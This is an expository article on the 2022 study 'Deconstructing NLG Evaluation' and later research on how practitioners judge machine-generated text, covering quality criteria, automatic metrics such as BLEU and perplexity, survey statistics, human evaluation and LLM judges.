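# Deconstructing NLG Evaluation: the 2022 study of how practitioners judge machine-written text

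## What the study asked, and what its numbers can show

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of new or altered text by a computer system. It includes translation, summarization, chatbots and suggested email replies. Judging these systems is hard, mainly because most tasks have many good answers. "The meeting is off" and "they cancelled today's call" can report the same fact with no important word in common, so a program that scores a sentence by its overlap with a human-written one will give a low score to a good answer that uses different words. What counts as good also depends on the use. A summary of a patient's notes has to get the dose right, while a story generator has to keep the reader interested. *Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview of the field, lists fluency, correctness, completeness and appropriateness among the properties that people rate, often on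 a five-point scale. For properties that appear only when somebody uses the system, it suggests usability surveys and think-aloud tasks.

In July 2022, six researchers published *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, a study of how practitioners judge machine-written text. They interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 61. Kaitlyn Zhou was at Stanford University. Su Lin Blodgett, Adam Trischler, Kaheer Suleman, Alexandra Olteanu and Hal Daumé III were at Microsoft Research, and Daumé was also at the University of Maryland. They defined a practitioner as anyone with experience researching, developing, deploying or evaluating NLG systems, including academics. The study appeared four months before ChatGPT's release, so its participants were describing an earlier generation of systems.

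Researchers had repeatedly surveyed published papers and counted the metrics and rating tasks in them. Such counts show what evaluators used but seldom why, because papers seldom give a reason. For *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues read 110 papers from two 2023 conferences and recorded every use of an automatic metric, meaning a score that a program computes without a human judge. They found no rationale in 76.9% of cases, and in another 10.3% only the remark that earlier work had done the same. Newer surveys of the literature have the same limit. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a language model read each paper and reported whether it dealt with NLG and whether it used automatic metrics, language models as judges, or human evaluation, but not why its authors chose those methods. Zhou and colleagues instead asked practitioners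 about their goals, assumptions and constraints, which rarely appear in papers.

### From a goal to a score

*Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* organizes its questions using measurement modeling, a practice from the quantitative social sciences that Jacobs and Wallach (2021) proposed to computer scientists in *Measurement and Fairness*. It starts from the fact that many things worth measuring are unobservable. Researchers infer socioeconomic status, for example, from income, education or occupation, and each choice of proxy carries an assumption. Jacobs and Wallach call the unobservable thing a construct, and the step that turns it into numbers its operationalization.

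In one of their examples, some American health programs wanted to enroll the patients with the greatest care needs and used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Black patients had less access to care than white patients with comparable needs, so their care had very different costs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Predicting costs perfectly would not have fixed this, because the mistake was treating cost as need.

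In NLG, the idea involves four parts: a goal for the system, a quality criterion that reflects the goal, a way to measure the criterion (its operationalization), and a score. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system meant to help users write fluently. A team building one might choose the fluency of its output as the criterion. The survey script defines fluent text as text that "flows well" and is not a sequence of unconnected parts. To score fluency, the team could use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts each next word of a text (lower is better), or pay crowdworkers to rate the system's suggestions from one to five.

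Each step from goal to score can introduce a mismatch. The goal concerns what users write, but the criterion is the fluency of the system's suggestions, which don't help if nobody accepts them. Predictable wording gets a better perplexity score, so a dull sentence can beat an apt one. The score also depends on which texts the team tested and, with human raters, on who rated them. A team that reports only that "fluency improved" treats all these steps as one, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that combining steps in this way makes mismatches hard to anticipate.

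They test operationalizations for two properties. Reliability concerns repetition: do similar inputs, perhaps at different times, yield similar outputs? Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the intended concept. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, carried the standard algebra of educational testing over to NLG to make the difference precise. An observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E, which averages out to zero over repeated measurements. Reliability is the share of the variation in X, across the systems under comparison, that comes from T:

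reliability = var(T) / var(X) = 1 − var(E) / var(X)

Nobody observes the true score T directly, but an evaluator can estimate reliability by scoring the same outputs twice and correlating the two sets of scores. Perplexity is perfectly reliable by this test because a fixed model computes the same number from the same text every time. It may still be a poor measure of fluency. Low validity shows up as systematic error, which averaging can't remove because it recurs with every repetition.

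However, poor reliability limits how strong the evidence for validity can be. As Xiao and colleagues note, the correlation between a metric and a trusted measure cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a metric had a reliability of 0.81 and the expert ratings a reliability of 0.49, their correlation would be only 0.63 even if the underlying true scores agreed perfectly.

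Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of evidence for validity and treat it as a matter of degree. No single coefficient measures it. For the writing assistant, an evaluator could ask whether perplexity covers every aspect of fluency (content validity) and whether it agrees with established measures of fluency (convergent validity). The evaluator could also ask whether perplexity tracks something besides fluency, such as conformity to standard grammar (discriminant validity), and whether it predicts which suggestions users keep (predictive validity).

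Blodgett and Olteanu later helped refine the scheme. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) place an explicit definition between the loose idea and the measuring instrument, so that people without technical training can dispute the definition before it is written into code. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) extends the same concern to large language models. It reviews 445 conference articles to check whether the benchmarks developers use to compare these models have construct validity.

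### Interviews first, then a survey

Zhou and colleagues first ran five pilot interviews to find unclear questions. The final interviews took place by video and lasted 45 minutes, and each participant received a $25 gift card. The researchers report 18 interviewees from 12 organizations but do not state whether this count includes the pilots. Eight interviewees worked in academia, eight in industry and two in both. Interviewers asked about each person's projects and goals, then the criteria they cared about, and only then how they measured those criteria. Questions about harmful effects came up throughout.

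Zhou and colleagues divided the transcripts among themselves for open coding, which means labeling passages without a list of categories fixed in advance. They then all discussed the labels and agreed on clusters. To arrange the clusters into themes, they returned to measurement modeling and separated what practitioners want to measure from how they measure it. The division between criteria and practices in the findings is therefore partly their own, since it was already in the interview script. They also anonymized the interviewees' remarks and paraphrased them for brevity and clarity, so a quotation conveys a speaker's point but cannot support an argument about exact wording.

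The research team built the survey around the interview themes and piloted it with three industry researchers. They used three of its open-text questions to filter out spammers, which left 61 usable responses. Each respondent described the NLG system whose evaluation they knew best and answered many of the questions with that system in mind. Other questions were about NLG evaluation in general, so a respondent's stated practice and stated belief may refer to different things.

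The authors recruited participants for both parts by snowball sampling. In this method, described by Parker, Scott and Geddes (2019) in *Snowball Sampling*, researchers start with a few contacts, or "seeds", who recommend further participants, who recommend others in turn. The seeds in this study were researchers and industry groups whom the authors knew well, reached by email, and the authors' followers on social media.

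### Reading the percentages

Most of the published percentages combine "agree" with "strongly agree", or "often" with "always". If 54% agree with a statement, the remaining 46% may not all have rejected it, because they include everyone who chose the neutral option. Respondents could pick up to three quality criteria as the most important, so those shares add up to far more than 100%.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) misreports the study when it says that 71% of the respondents trust manual inspection "over automated approaches". Zhou and colleagues asked respondents to judge the reliability of each method separately, not to compare them. Of the respondents, 71% accepted manual inspection by practitioners and 50% accepted automatic metrics, so at least a fifth must have accepted both.

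The paper splits many results into "academic" and "non-academic" respondents. Of the 61 respondents, 31 work only in academia, 17 only in industry, 10 in both, and 3 in government or non-governmental organizations. The "academics" are evidently the 31 who work only in academia, and the "non-academics" are the other 30. For example, Zhou and colleagues report that 90% of academics, 63% of non-academics and 77% of all respondents evaluate in order to report results in a paper, and these percentages match 28 of 31, 19 of 30 and 47 of 61. A third of the "non-academics" therefore also work in academia, which probably blurs the contrast between the groups.

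The paper gives no margins of error, but the textbook formula gives a rough estimate. For a share p among n randomly chosen people, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a result of 50% among 61 people, the margin is about 12 points either way. For the same result within one of the two groups, it is about 18 points. Percentages that cover only some respondents, such as those who use crowdworkers, are even less precise.

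For a gap between the groups, the uncertainties of both combine. Two of the reported gaps look similar in size and turn out differently:

| Answer | Academia only (31) | Everyone else (30) | Gap | Rough 95% range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluates in order to report results in a paper | 90% | 63% | 27 points | 7 to 47 points |
| Agrees that metrics from one NLG task can reliably serve others | 32% | 53% | 21 points | −3 to 45 points |

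The gap over reporting in papers is distinguishable from zero, though its true size could be almost anything from slight to enormous. Academics may well be more skeptical of reusing metrics, but 61 answers are too few to distinguish that gap from zero. Even gaps that pass this test should be read with caution, because Zhou and colleagues print split figures only where they saw a gap, and they print more than thirty pairs. Among that many comparisons, one or two would be likely to pass by chance alone.

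### Why the true uncertainty is larger

The calculated margins of error assume a random sample, but this study recruited participants through friends and social media. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American association of opinion researchers, restricts the margin of sampling error to surveys in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. This study does not meet that condition, so its margins are best read as the minimum uncertainty, which would remain even if the survey had no other sources of error.

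One reason is bias. A margin of error describes how much results would vary if someone repeated the survey, not whether they would center on the right value. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* gives the example of a survey with a margin of 3 points and an upward bias of 10 points, whose estimates will usually be 7 to 13 points too high. More respondents would shrink the margin but not the bias. Readers can only guess at the direction of any bias in the NLG study. Several of its authors study the harms of language technology, and their contacts may worry about those harms more than the field at large does.

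Referral also makes respondents resemble one another, so each new answer adds less information than an independent one would. The size of this effect is unknown here. *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* cites simulations of a related referral method on 85 known networks of sex workers and drug users, in which the variance was typically 5 to 10 times that of simple random sampling. A similar increase would widen a 12-point margin of error to roughly 30 to 40 points. NLG researchers who answer a social media post are a very different case, so these simulations show how much referral can increase error but don't estimate its effect on this survey.

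Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the wider field to which NLG belongs. They defined their population as people with at least two recent papers in the field's main venues, counted 6,323 of them, and obtained 327 eligible responses. They also relied on volunteers, but they could compare their sample with membership records, and found that 58% of their respondents were in the United States, against 35% of members. Zhou and colleagues had no comparable list, because nobody keeps a register of everyone who builds or tests text generators.

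"Deconstructing NLG Evaluation" calls its statistics "only indicative" and notes that the interviews and the survey were only in English. The participants mostly do research, work on English-language systems, and live in the Global North. Of the 61 survey participants, 45 were professors, researchers, postdocs or graduate students, and only six were engineers or data scientists. The results are a weak guide to how, say, a product team in Jakarta judges the Indonesian text its system generates.

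How much these weaknesses matter depends on the claim. A few clear cases are enough to show that an assumption exists among practitioners, regardless of how the researchers found them. One interviewee described trying not to think about users. This shows that some people evaluate NLG systems this way, and evaluators elsewhere can ask whether their own teams do the same. Bailey and Brick (2024), in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, make a similar distinction for volunteer internet panels. Brick considers the panels potentially quite justified for exploring a subject but doubts that their confidence intervals are robust enough for inference.

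Any estimate of how common the assumption is depends heavily on the sample, and 39% could easily be 25% or 55% in the field as a whole. If no interviewee mentions an assumption, that is also weak evidence that practitioners don't hold it. Even if one practitioner in twenty held it, a random sample of 18 would include none of them about 40% of the time.

Outside evidence supports some of the frequencies. Among the academics in the survey, 94% said they always or often use automatic metrics, and Schmidtová and colleagues found such metrics in 98 of the 102 papers that evaluated a system. Beliefs about fairness or neutral language can't be checked against published papers in this way, so the 61 answers on those topics have little outside support.

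## Quality criteria and the metrics that stand in for them

Practitioners in the survey by Zhou and colleagues chose correctness most often. They could select up to three criteria from a list of eight with short definitions.

| Criterion | What the survey meant by it | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The text is true to its input | 77% |
| Usability | People can use the text for the task at hand | 49% |
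| Coherence | The text has a logical, meaningful structure | 47% |
| Fluency | The text flows well | 44% |
| Readability | The text is easy to read | 21% |
| Clarity | The text is easy to understand | 21% |

The ranking partly reflects how the list divides up quality. Someone who cares about how a text reads could choose fluency, readability, clarity or naturalness, which splits support among those four criteria, while correctness had no near-synonym on the list.

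Usability is the only criterion in the table that people can't judge from the text and its input alone. It was more popular outside academia (60%) than inside (38%), though a gap of that size in this sample could be due to chance. 26% of all respondents and 39% of academics had no plans to deploy their system, so they had little opportunity to observe its usability.

When asked why they evaluate, respondents could check every answer that applied, and 77% checked reporting results in a paper. Reporting to a research community was a goal for 59%, and reporting to a team or manager was a goal for 53% of non-academics and 19% of academics. *Results-Actionability Gap* restates the 77% as the share who evaluate "primarily" for papers rather than to guide deployment. That doesn't follow, because a respondent could check both papers and the upkeep of a deployed system. The figure does support a weaker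 concern that Zhou and colleagues raise. If publication is a major goal, evaluators have a reason to prefer measures that reviewers already know.

### Two confusions

In the interviews, practitioners sometimes conflated different criteria. One said that linguists clearly distinguish fluency from grammaticality but that most people in language processing don't know the difference. "Me and my sister take it at night" is fluent but breaks a rule of standard English, while a series of grammatical sentences with no connection between them isn't fluent. An evaluator who asks for "fluency" without defining it may get a judgment of either one. Penalizing nonstandard grammar as a lack of fluency may also be unfair.

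A few interview remarks are weak evidence, but published papers show the same problem. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a review of two decades of complaints about NLG evaluation, cites a study of 165 papers in which "fluency" covered 15 different criteria. Of the 478 rating questions in that study, 279 came without a definition of the criterion.

Practitioners also confused criteria with metrics. When interviewers asked about performance criteria, one person replied that the team had to make a good text generator and had ensured that its perplexity was on par with the state of the art. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody can judge whether perplexity is a good measure of a generator without first defining what a good generator does.

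The question's wording may have encouraged this answer, since an engineer could reasonably take "performance criteria" to mean metrics. The same interviewee also said the available metrics "all have issues", so the answer seems more likely to reflect habit than ignorance, though habit can still keep a team from asking what its scores are for.

### What perplexity and word overlap measure

For a text of N words, perplexity turns the probabilities that a language model assigned to those words into one number:

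perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(word | preceding words))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Developers usually test a generator by measuring its perplexity on human-written text it has not seen before. The generator writes nothing in this test, so the score doesn't measure whether its own sentences would be true or useful. Developers also score generated text by measuring a model's perplexity on it, which favors predictable wording.

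BLEU, which was developed for machine translation, and ROUGE, the standard metric for summaries, count the words and word sequences that an output shares with a human-written reference. Suppose the reference is "The medicine should not be taken with milk." An output that drops "not" reverses the advice, yet all seven of its words match the reference, while "Avoid dairy when taking this drug" gives the right advice and matches none.

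Counting single words simplifies BLEU. The full metric also counts sequences of two, three and four words, and it marks down outputs shorter than the reference:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single words that match the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on. For the dangerous sentence, the shares are 7/7, 5/6, 3/5 and 1/4, and the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 8/7), or about 0.87, which gives a score of about 0.52 out of 1. The safe paraphrase still scores zero. Such reversals are less common when evaluators compute BLEU over a whole test set, as they normally do, sometimes with several references, but the formula still gives "not" no more weight than "the".

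Newer metrics such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of words, so "dairy" can count as close to "milk". Gehrmann and colleagues say these metrics are still sensitive to shared words and can give high scores to sentences that look alike but differ in meaning. They also describe a test on news summaries in which ROUGE did not correlate significantly with the quality of either the content or the language. They consider the metrics most trustworthy for ranking whole translation systems.

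Many practitioners know about these limits and use the metrics anyway. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 85% always or often used automatic metrics, while 50% agreed that standard metrics were reliable for their own system. At least 35% therefore used metrics regularly without agreeing that they were reliable, although some of these may have been neutral rather than distrustful. Similarly, 57% regularly used metrics borrowed from other NLG tasks, while 43% thought that such metrics could work reliably outside their original task. Among academics, the figures were 68% and 32%, so at least 36% regularly borrowed metrics without agreeing that borrowing is reliable.

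Convention probably explains much of this. When respondents ranked what guides their evaluations, 55% placed existing standards and practices in their top three, and 67% of academics did.

### The argument against the kitchen sink

A team that distrusts every metric could simply compute all of them. In the survey, 54% agreed that it is good practice to evaluate with as many automatic metrics as possible. One interviewee described throwing everything "at the wall" and adding each new metric to the suite. Zhou and colleagues call this a "kitchen sink" approach and object to it in a few sentences, which come to roughly this argument:

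1. Every available metric misses part of what makes a text good, and some reward properties that the system doesn't need.
2. A team that has not stated its goals and criteria has no basis for deciding which scores matter.
3. The more scores such a team computes, the likelier it is that some will improve after a change, whether or not the text got better.
4. Extra metrics can therefore create an appearance of progress. They can also lead people to expect gains on metrics that are irrelevant to the system.

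The first premise is well supported. The third follows partly from arithmetic. If a useless change had a 5% chance of noticeably improving each of ten independent metrics, it would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of improving at least one. Real metrics are correlated, which lowers that figure but also means that five rising scores are not five independent confirmations.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. A team that names its main metric in advance and gives the reason can compute twenty others without much risk. The argument therefore applies to teams that lack criteria, and some of the 54% who like many metrics do have them.

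One argument for reporting many metrics is that imperfect metrics may complement one another. An interviewee defended a long list because no metric was "a superset of any others". Gehrmann and colleagues also hold that no paper should rely on a single metric. They were troubled that 69% of the papers introducing summarization models at the field's main conferences in 2021 used only ROUGE.

Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether metrics complement one another, using 270,000 scores from nine datasets in dialogue, image description, summarization and translation. Two automatic metrics ranked a pair of systems in opposite order about 20% of the time, while an automatic metric and a human rating did so about 35% of the time. They also trained a model to predict human ratings from all the automatic metrics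 together, and its correlation with the actual ratings rarely exceeded 0.4.

This is strong evidence against adding one more metric of the same kind, but weaker evidence against mixed sets, because the metrics in the test mostly measured similarity to a reference. A metric that detects factual errors might add more. Human ratings of supposedly different criteria disagreed only 16% of the time, less often than the automatic metrics did. Colombo and colleagues suggest that good systems tend to be good at everything, but raters who don't separate the criteria would produce the same pattern.

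Combining metrics can help when somebody checks which ones contribute. *Bidimensional Leaderboards* (2021) describes a weighted sum of metrics, with weights chosen to predict human judgments and a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful metrics toward zero. In some cases the sum tracked human judgments better than any single metric. This supports using a selected set of metrics rather than every one available.

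Another reason to keep a flawed metric is to compare new systems with older ones. If earlier papers reported only BLEU, a new system needs a BLEU score for a direct comparison. Zhou and colleagues liken this to technical debt, the software engineer's term for old shortcuts that later work has to accommodate. This is a fair reason to report the old metric, labeled as a point of comparison, but it doesn't make the score better evidence of quality.

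Zhou and colleagues want teams that use many metrics to justify them thoroughly, and not to use so many because their goals and criteria are unclear. They also want more research on what each metric can measure and how it relates to outcomes for users. Schmidtová and colleagues, who counted 283 different metrics in the papers they read, add that authors should explain how their chosen metrics complement one another. In the medicine example, a team might name correctness as its criterion, check negations and doses directly, and report ROUGE only for comparison.

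### Papers and products since 2022

Published research has changed slowly. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Jing Yang and colleagues collected 14,171 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three language models extracted each paper's tasks, metrics and criteria. A majority vote settled the yes-or-no questions, and another model checked the results. The researchers then analyzed the 3,334 papers that covered the 30 most common text-generation tasks.

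Automatic metrics appear in about 95% of the papers. BLEU has become less common in machine translation papers, but 61.8% still used it in 2025, down from 88.6% in 2020. The extraction behind these figures is imperfect. In a check of 110 papers, human and model labels for whether a paper used automatic metrics matched only about 75% of the time. Most of the mismatches came from papers that the human readers did not count as NLG, and agreement on the rest was 92.5%.

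Yang and colleagues also read 50 of the papers by hand to see whether they said what their metrics measured. Of 183 mentions of a metric, one reader found a named criterion in 28% and the other in 36%, and they agreed on 21%. Only 6% of the papers gave a criterion for every metric. Papers used perplexity to measure fluency in one place and coherence or style in others. These figures don't prove confusion, since an author may know what a metric measures without writing it down. But they show that the gap Zhou and colleagues found in interviews also appears in published papers.

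For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Willem van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products in fields such as health care, law and education, between February and May 2025. Most were building on existing large language models rather than training their own. They tended to select fewer metrics, whereas the earlier interviewees added more. One wanted only measures "that I can actively do something to improve".

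Fourteen practitioners said they worked out their criteria from user feedback, expert advice and their own reactions to outputs. One, for example, defined "useful" as "saves money or improves quality". Thirteen found it hard to decide what to measure, and van der Maden and colleagues report that participants still confused criteria with measurements.

A team that uses fewer metrics hasn't necessarily thought more clearly about what to measure. One team reported only the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, because colleagues could follow a single figure even if they didn't know what it meant. That is a sensible way to communicate a result, but it doesn't make F1 a valid metric.

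The two interview studies differ in both their date and their participants' occupation, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Yang's papers suggest that occupation does, because researchers saw the same change in technology and mostly kept their metrics. Product teams also have no reviewers who expect BLEU scores.

The 2022 survey complicates this explanation. Zhou and colleagues report that 54% favored using as many metrics as possible, with no gap between academics and non-academics. However, at least 14 of the 30 non-academics held research positions, so the survey included few people like those van der Maden interviewed. Product teams are not always selective either. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study at Microsoft in which 46.5% reported choosing metrics ad hoc. The audience for an evaluation looks like the better explanation, but confirming it would require a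 survey that asked researchers and product builders the same questions at the same time.

Reiter (2026), who has worked in the field since 1990, argues in the short history *NLG Evaluation* that large language models almost always write fluently, so testing for readability has become less useful. Evaluators now need to look for false statements, omissions and text that doesn't suit its context. Comparing output with a human-written reference also makes less sense when the system may write better than the human did.

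Reiter's claim is a specialist's judgment, but the counts by Yang and colleagues are consistent with it. Researchers have assessed fluency less often in human evaluations of dialogue systems and summaries, and have increasingly checked summaries for omissions and factual accuracy. The share choosing fluency, 44% in 2022, would probably be smaller today, while the case for correctness has become stronger.

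Reiter adds that averages hide rare, serious failures. A medical system that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time is unacceptable, yet a single missing "not" in a thousand sentences would hardly change an average score.

### From a loose idea to a measurement

Helpfulness, safety and appropriateness are even harder to define than fluency. Wallach and colleagues adapted a framework from political science for measuring such concepts in generative AI. Its four levels are the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements. They illustrate it with text that demeans social groups, but helpfulness in a pharmacy chatbot would illustrate it equally well.

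The background concept is everything people might mean by "helpful", such as quick, friendly, thorough or safe. *Systematization* narrows this to an explicit definition and connects it to things people can observe. The pharmacy might decide that an answer is helpful if it addresses the question, includes every relevant restriction in the drug's leaflet, and doesn't contradict the leaflet. The pharmacy must also decide how to combine these indicators. If it added them up, an answer with a dangerous error could still score two out of three, so it might require all three.

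*Operationalization* turns the definition into instruments. The pharmacy could have pharmacists check each answer, with written guidelines, worked examples and a trial round to expose ambiguities. *Application* uses these instruments on actual answers, so the pharmacy must decide whose questions to sample. Under this scheme, "Avoid dairy when taking this drug" passes and the sentence without "not" fails, whereas BLEU scores the sentence without "not" higher.

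*Interrogation* means checking whether the results can be trusted, using the kinds of validity evidence that Jacobs and Wallach described. For example, evaluators could check whether patients who receive "helpful" answers take their medicine correctly, or whether the score merely tracks length. Wallach and colleagues also include the consequences of measuring. A rule that requires answers to include every restriction could lead developers to favor long, cautious answers that patients don't finish.

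The main benefit is that a team can tell where its disagreements lie. If a nurse says a helpful answer should also suggest what to drink instead of milk, the dispute is about the definition. If two pharmacists disagree about whether "dairy" is specific enough, the guidelines need work. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument, so nobody can tell the two kinds of dispute apart.

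They answer several objections, including that current evaluations "kind of work" and that the procedure is a rigmarole, but concede that adoption would take a lot of work. They don't test whether teams that follow the steps make better decisions, and practitioners have some reason for caution. One person in the study by van der Maden and colleagues complained that the available frameworks were all academic and that nobody had tried them in a product.

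Another interviewee had tried something close to systematization. A meeting to clear up what colleagues meant revealed that designers, product managers and engineers were talking about different things. They settled on "groundedness", the degree to which the customer's documents support an answer, because people rejected it less than the other options. When the interviewee asked the developers what they would do about a groundedness score of 0.5, they still had no answer.

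## Human evaluation and the language models that now share its work

Researchers usually test an automatic metric by comparing its scores with people's ratings. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that this is always or often the right way to judge a metric, and one interviewee called human evaluation "the gold standard". But the term can refer to at least four activities. Crowdworkers rate outputs for pay on platforms such as Mechanical Turk. Experts, such as linguists or English teachers, rate outputs or comment on them in detail. Developers read their own system's output. Users of a deployed system show what they think of it by accepting its suggestions, ignoring them or complaining.

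| Who judges | Always or often use this method | Consider it reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 34% | 56% |
| Developers reading outputs | 77% | 71% |
| Users of a deployed system | 30% | 89% |
| Experts | 25% | Not asked |

Overall, 89% of respondents regularly use at least one form of human evaluation. They rated the reliability of each method separately, and their ratings show that they don't trust all human judgments equally. The question that 69% agreed with gave crowdsourced, expert and team evaluation as examples, so they may have had different standards in mind. The choice of standard can change whether a metric seems accurate. A crowdworker might give a high rating to a fluent sentence with the wrong dose in it, while a pharmacist would reject it, and a metric's score could match only one of their judgments.

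Respondents trust usage data most but seldom have it. Only 12% of academics and 46% of non-academics regularly evaluate with real users, and at least 59% of respondents consider usage data reliable without regularly running such evaluations. One reason is that systems can be hard to deploy, and 42% ranked the inability to deploy one among their three main constraints. Some of the trust may come from inexperience with the data. One of the 2022 interviewees who had user feedback said it came mostly from enterprise customers. Six of the product builders interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* doubted the value of simple signals such as a thumbs-down. In legal research, for example, a thumbs-down can't show which of several possible errors occurred.

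Expert annotators are also scarce. Half of respondents ranked the shortage among their main constraints, although 87% believe that experts always or often contribute something that standard crowdsourcing can't. Zhou and colleagues add that it is often unclear what expertise a task needs. One interviewee suggested that it includes familiarity with machine-written text, because safe, generic sentences easily impress newcomers.

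Practitioners often know little about the people whose judgments they use. Only 18% of those surveyed regularly have demographic information about the people who wrote or labeled their datasets. Among those who use crowdworkers, 30% regularly have this information about the raters.

### How metrics decide what people see

Many teams use human raters only for models that have already done well on automatic metrics, a practice called gating. Of the respondents who crowdsource evaluations, 47% said they always or often gate models this way. Zhou and colleagues don't give the size of this group. If it includes only the regular users of crowdsourcing, about 21 people, the margin of error is roughly 21 points either way.

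An invented example shows the risk:

| Model | Metric score | Human rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 3.1 |
| B | 30 | 3.4 |
| C | 27 | 3.3 |
| D | 24 | 4.2 |

If only the top two models on the metric advance, the raters see A and B, and the team chooses B without learning that people would have liked D much better. Across all four models, the correlation between metric and rating is −0.87, so the metric tends to favor the models people like less. The team can't discover this with ratings for only two models. Gating therefore leaves the team without much of the evidence it needs to judge whether the gate works.

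The argument for gating is that it saves money. One interviewee described a "huge search space" of possible models. If a team had 200 variants and wanted three ratings for each of 100 outputs per variant, it would need 60,000 ratings, many of them for models that barely work. A metric can remove those models cheaply. It is less dependable for choosing among decent candidates, because metrics and human raters often disagreed in the tests by Colombo and colleagues.

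Zhou and colleagues recommend that evaluators state whether one method decided what another could assess, but they don't call for an end to gating. A team could also send one rejected model, chosen at random, to the raters. In the example, this would give the team an even chance of finding D.

### Reading outputs by hand

Developers usually read outputs without a formal method. Of the 77% of respondents who regularly inspect text by hand, 38% (about 29% of all respondents) regularly follow one, such as a labeling scheme or a rule for choosing samples. One interviewee described reading many samples and choosing the model that "overall seems to be better". Zhou and colleagues worry that papers rarely describe these inspections, so readers can't tell how many outputs someone read or what counted as an error. Developers and the people who will use the system may also want different things.

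Van der Maden and colleagues are more sympathetic. Of their 19 interviewees, 12 began with "vibe checks", informal trials that give a feel for what a system does. One called them "irreplaceable". The products rely on general-purpose language models, so public benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job. The same prompt can produce different answers, and reasonable users may disagree about which is best. Even with a clear score, a team often can't tell which part of the product to change. But someone reading the outputs can notice a problem that nobody had thought to measure. Van der Maden and colleagues conclude that vibe checks may be a necessary adaptation to these models, and that researchers should help teams make the checks more systematic rather than try to replace them.

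This is a good argument for reading outputs, but it doesn't fully explain why people do it. The 2022 respondents were inspecting text by hand before the current generation of products existed. The habit may persist partly because inspecting text is quick.

The argument does not remove the need for documentation either. Only three of the interviewees could explain fairly clearly what they did during a vibe check. Developers can also misjudge what users will think. One team saw nothing wrong with its chatbot until a tester called it patronizing.

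Some of the best examples of vibe checks in the study are documented. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked whether each line sounded like a real person when spoken aloud, and recorded marks out of ten in a spreadsheet. Another interviewee kept a list of what made outputs good or bad and turned it into criteria. Both relied on taste, but a colleague could repeat the procedure and dispute a particular mark. An undocumented vibe check is fine for deciding what to try next, but if a team reports the result as evidence of quality, readers need to know how the team reached it.

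### LLM judges in research papers

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to rate or compare texts. It is much cheaper than a panel of people and can apply any criterion that fits in a prompt. Researchers hardly used such judges at the time of the 2022 study. Among the papers Yang and colleagues counted, the share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43%.

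A regression in the same study suggests that models are not simply replacing people. After Yang and colleagues controlled for year, task and conference, papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to report human evaluation as papers without one (95% interval 1.16 to 1.41). Of the 679 papers with LLM judges, 433 also used people.

Some replacement may still be happening. Authors who take evaluation seriously may use more of every method, which would produce the same ratio even if other authors were dropping human raters. Human evaluation was also about 14% less likely in 2025 than in 2020 in the regression, but the cause is unclear.

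People's role may be changing too. Of the 679 papers, 254 (37.4%) compared the LLM judge with human judgments, so some of the human work was checking the judge. Another 179 used both methods without comparing them, although in about three quarters of these, people and the LLM judged at least one of the same criteria. The abstract's figure of under 8% for validation is misleadingly low because its denominator includes papers that had no LLM judge to validate.

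When authors did compare LLM judges with people, agreement depended on the criterion. In 70 papers that researchers read by hand, LLM judges agreed moderately well with people on overall quality. For fluency and coherence, the median correlations were around 0.4 or lower, and results varied widely between papers.

A low correlation on fluency doesn't necessarily mean the judge is bad at assessing it. If nearly every output is fluent, the remaining differences in ratings may be mostly noise, and unreliable human ratings limit the correlation further. Not all correlations on fluency are low. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), a judge's fluency scores for 100 outputs had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme outputs, was 0.75.

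### What agreement with people can prove

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that even a high correlation would be weak evidence for an LLM judge. They question four common assumptions: that LLM judges can stand in for people, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale well and that they are cheap. Their objection to the first goes roughly like this:

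1. Researchers have mostly validated LLM judges by showing that their scores correlate with human ratings.
2. This supports the judges' validity only if the human ratings measure the intended criterion.
3. Human ratings in NLG often come from vague instructions and undefined criteria, as several studies have found, including the one by Zhou and colleagues.
4. Agreement with such ratings therefore doesn't show that a judge measures what it is supposed to.

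One of their examples is SummEval, a widely used set of human-rated summaries. Its raters judged fluency by whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, comparing five summaries at a time on a five-point scale. Researchers who tested LLM judges on these ratings changed the task. One group wrote its own definition of fluency and used a three-point scale. Another gave no definition and asked for a score out of ten or a choice between two summaries. As a result, the correlations between human and LLM judgments are based on answers to somewhat different questions.

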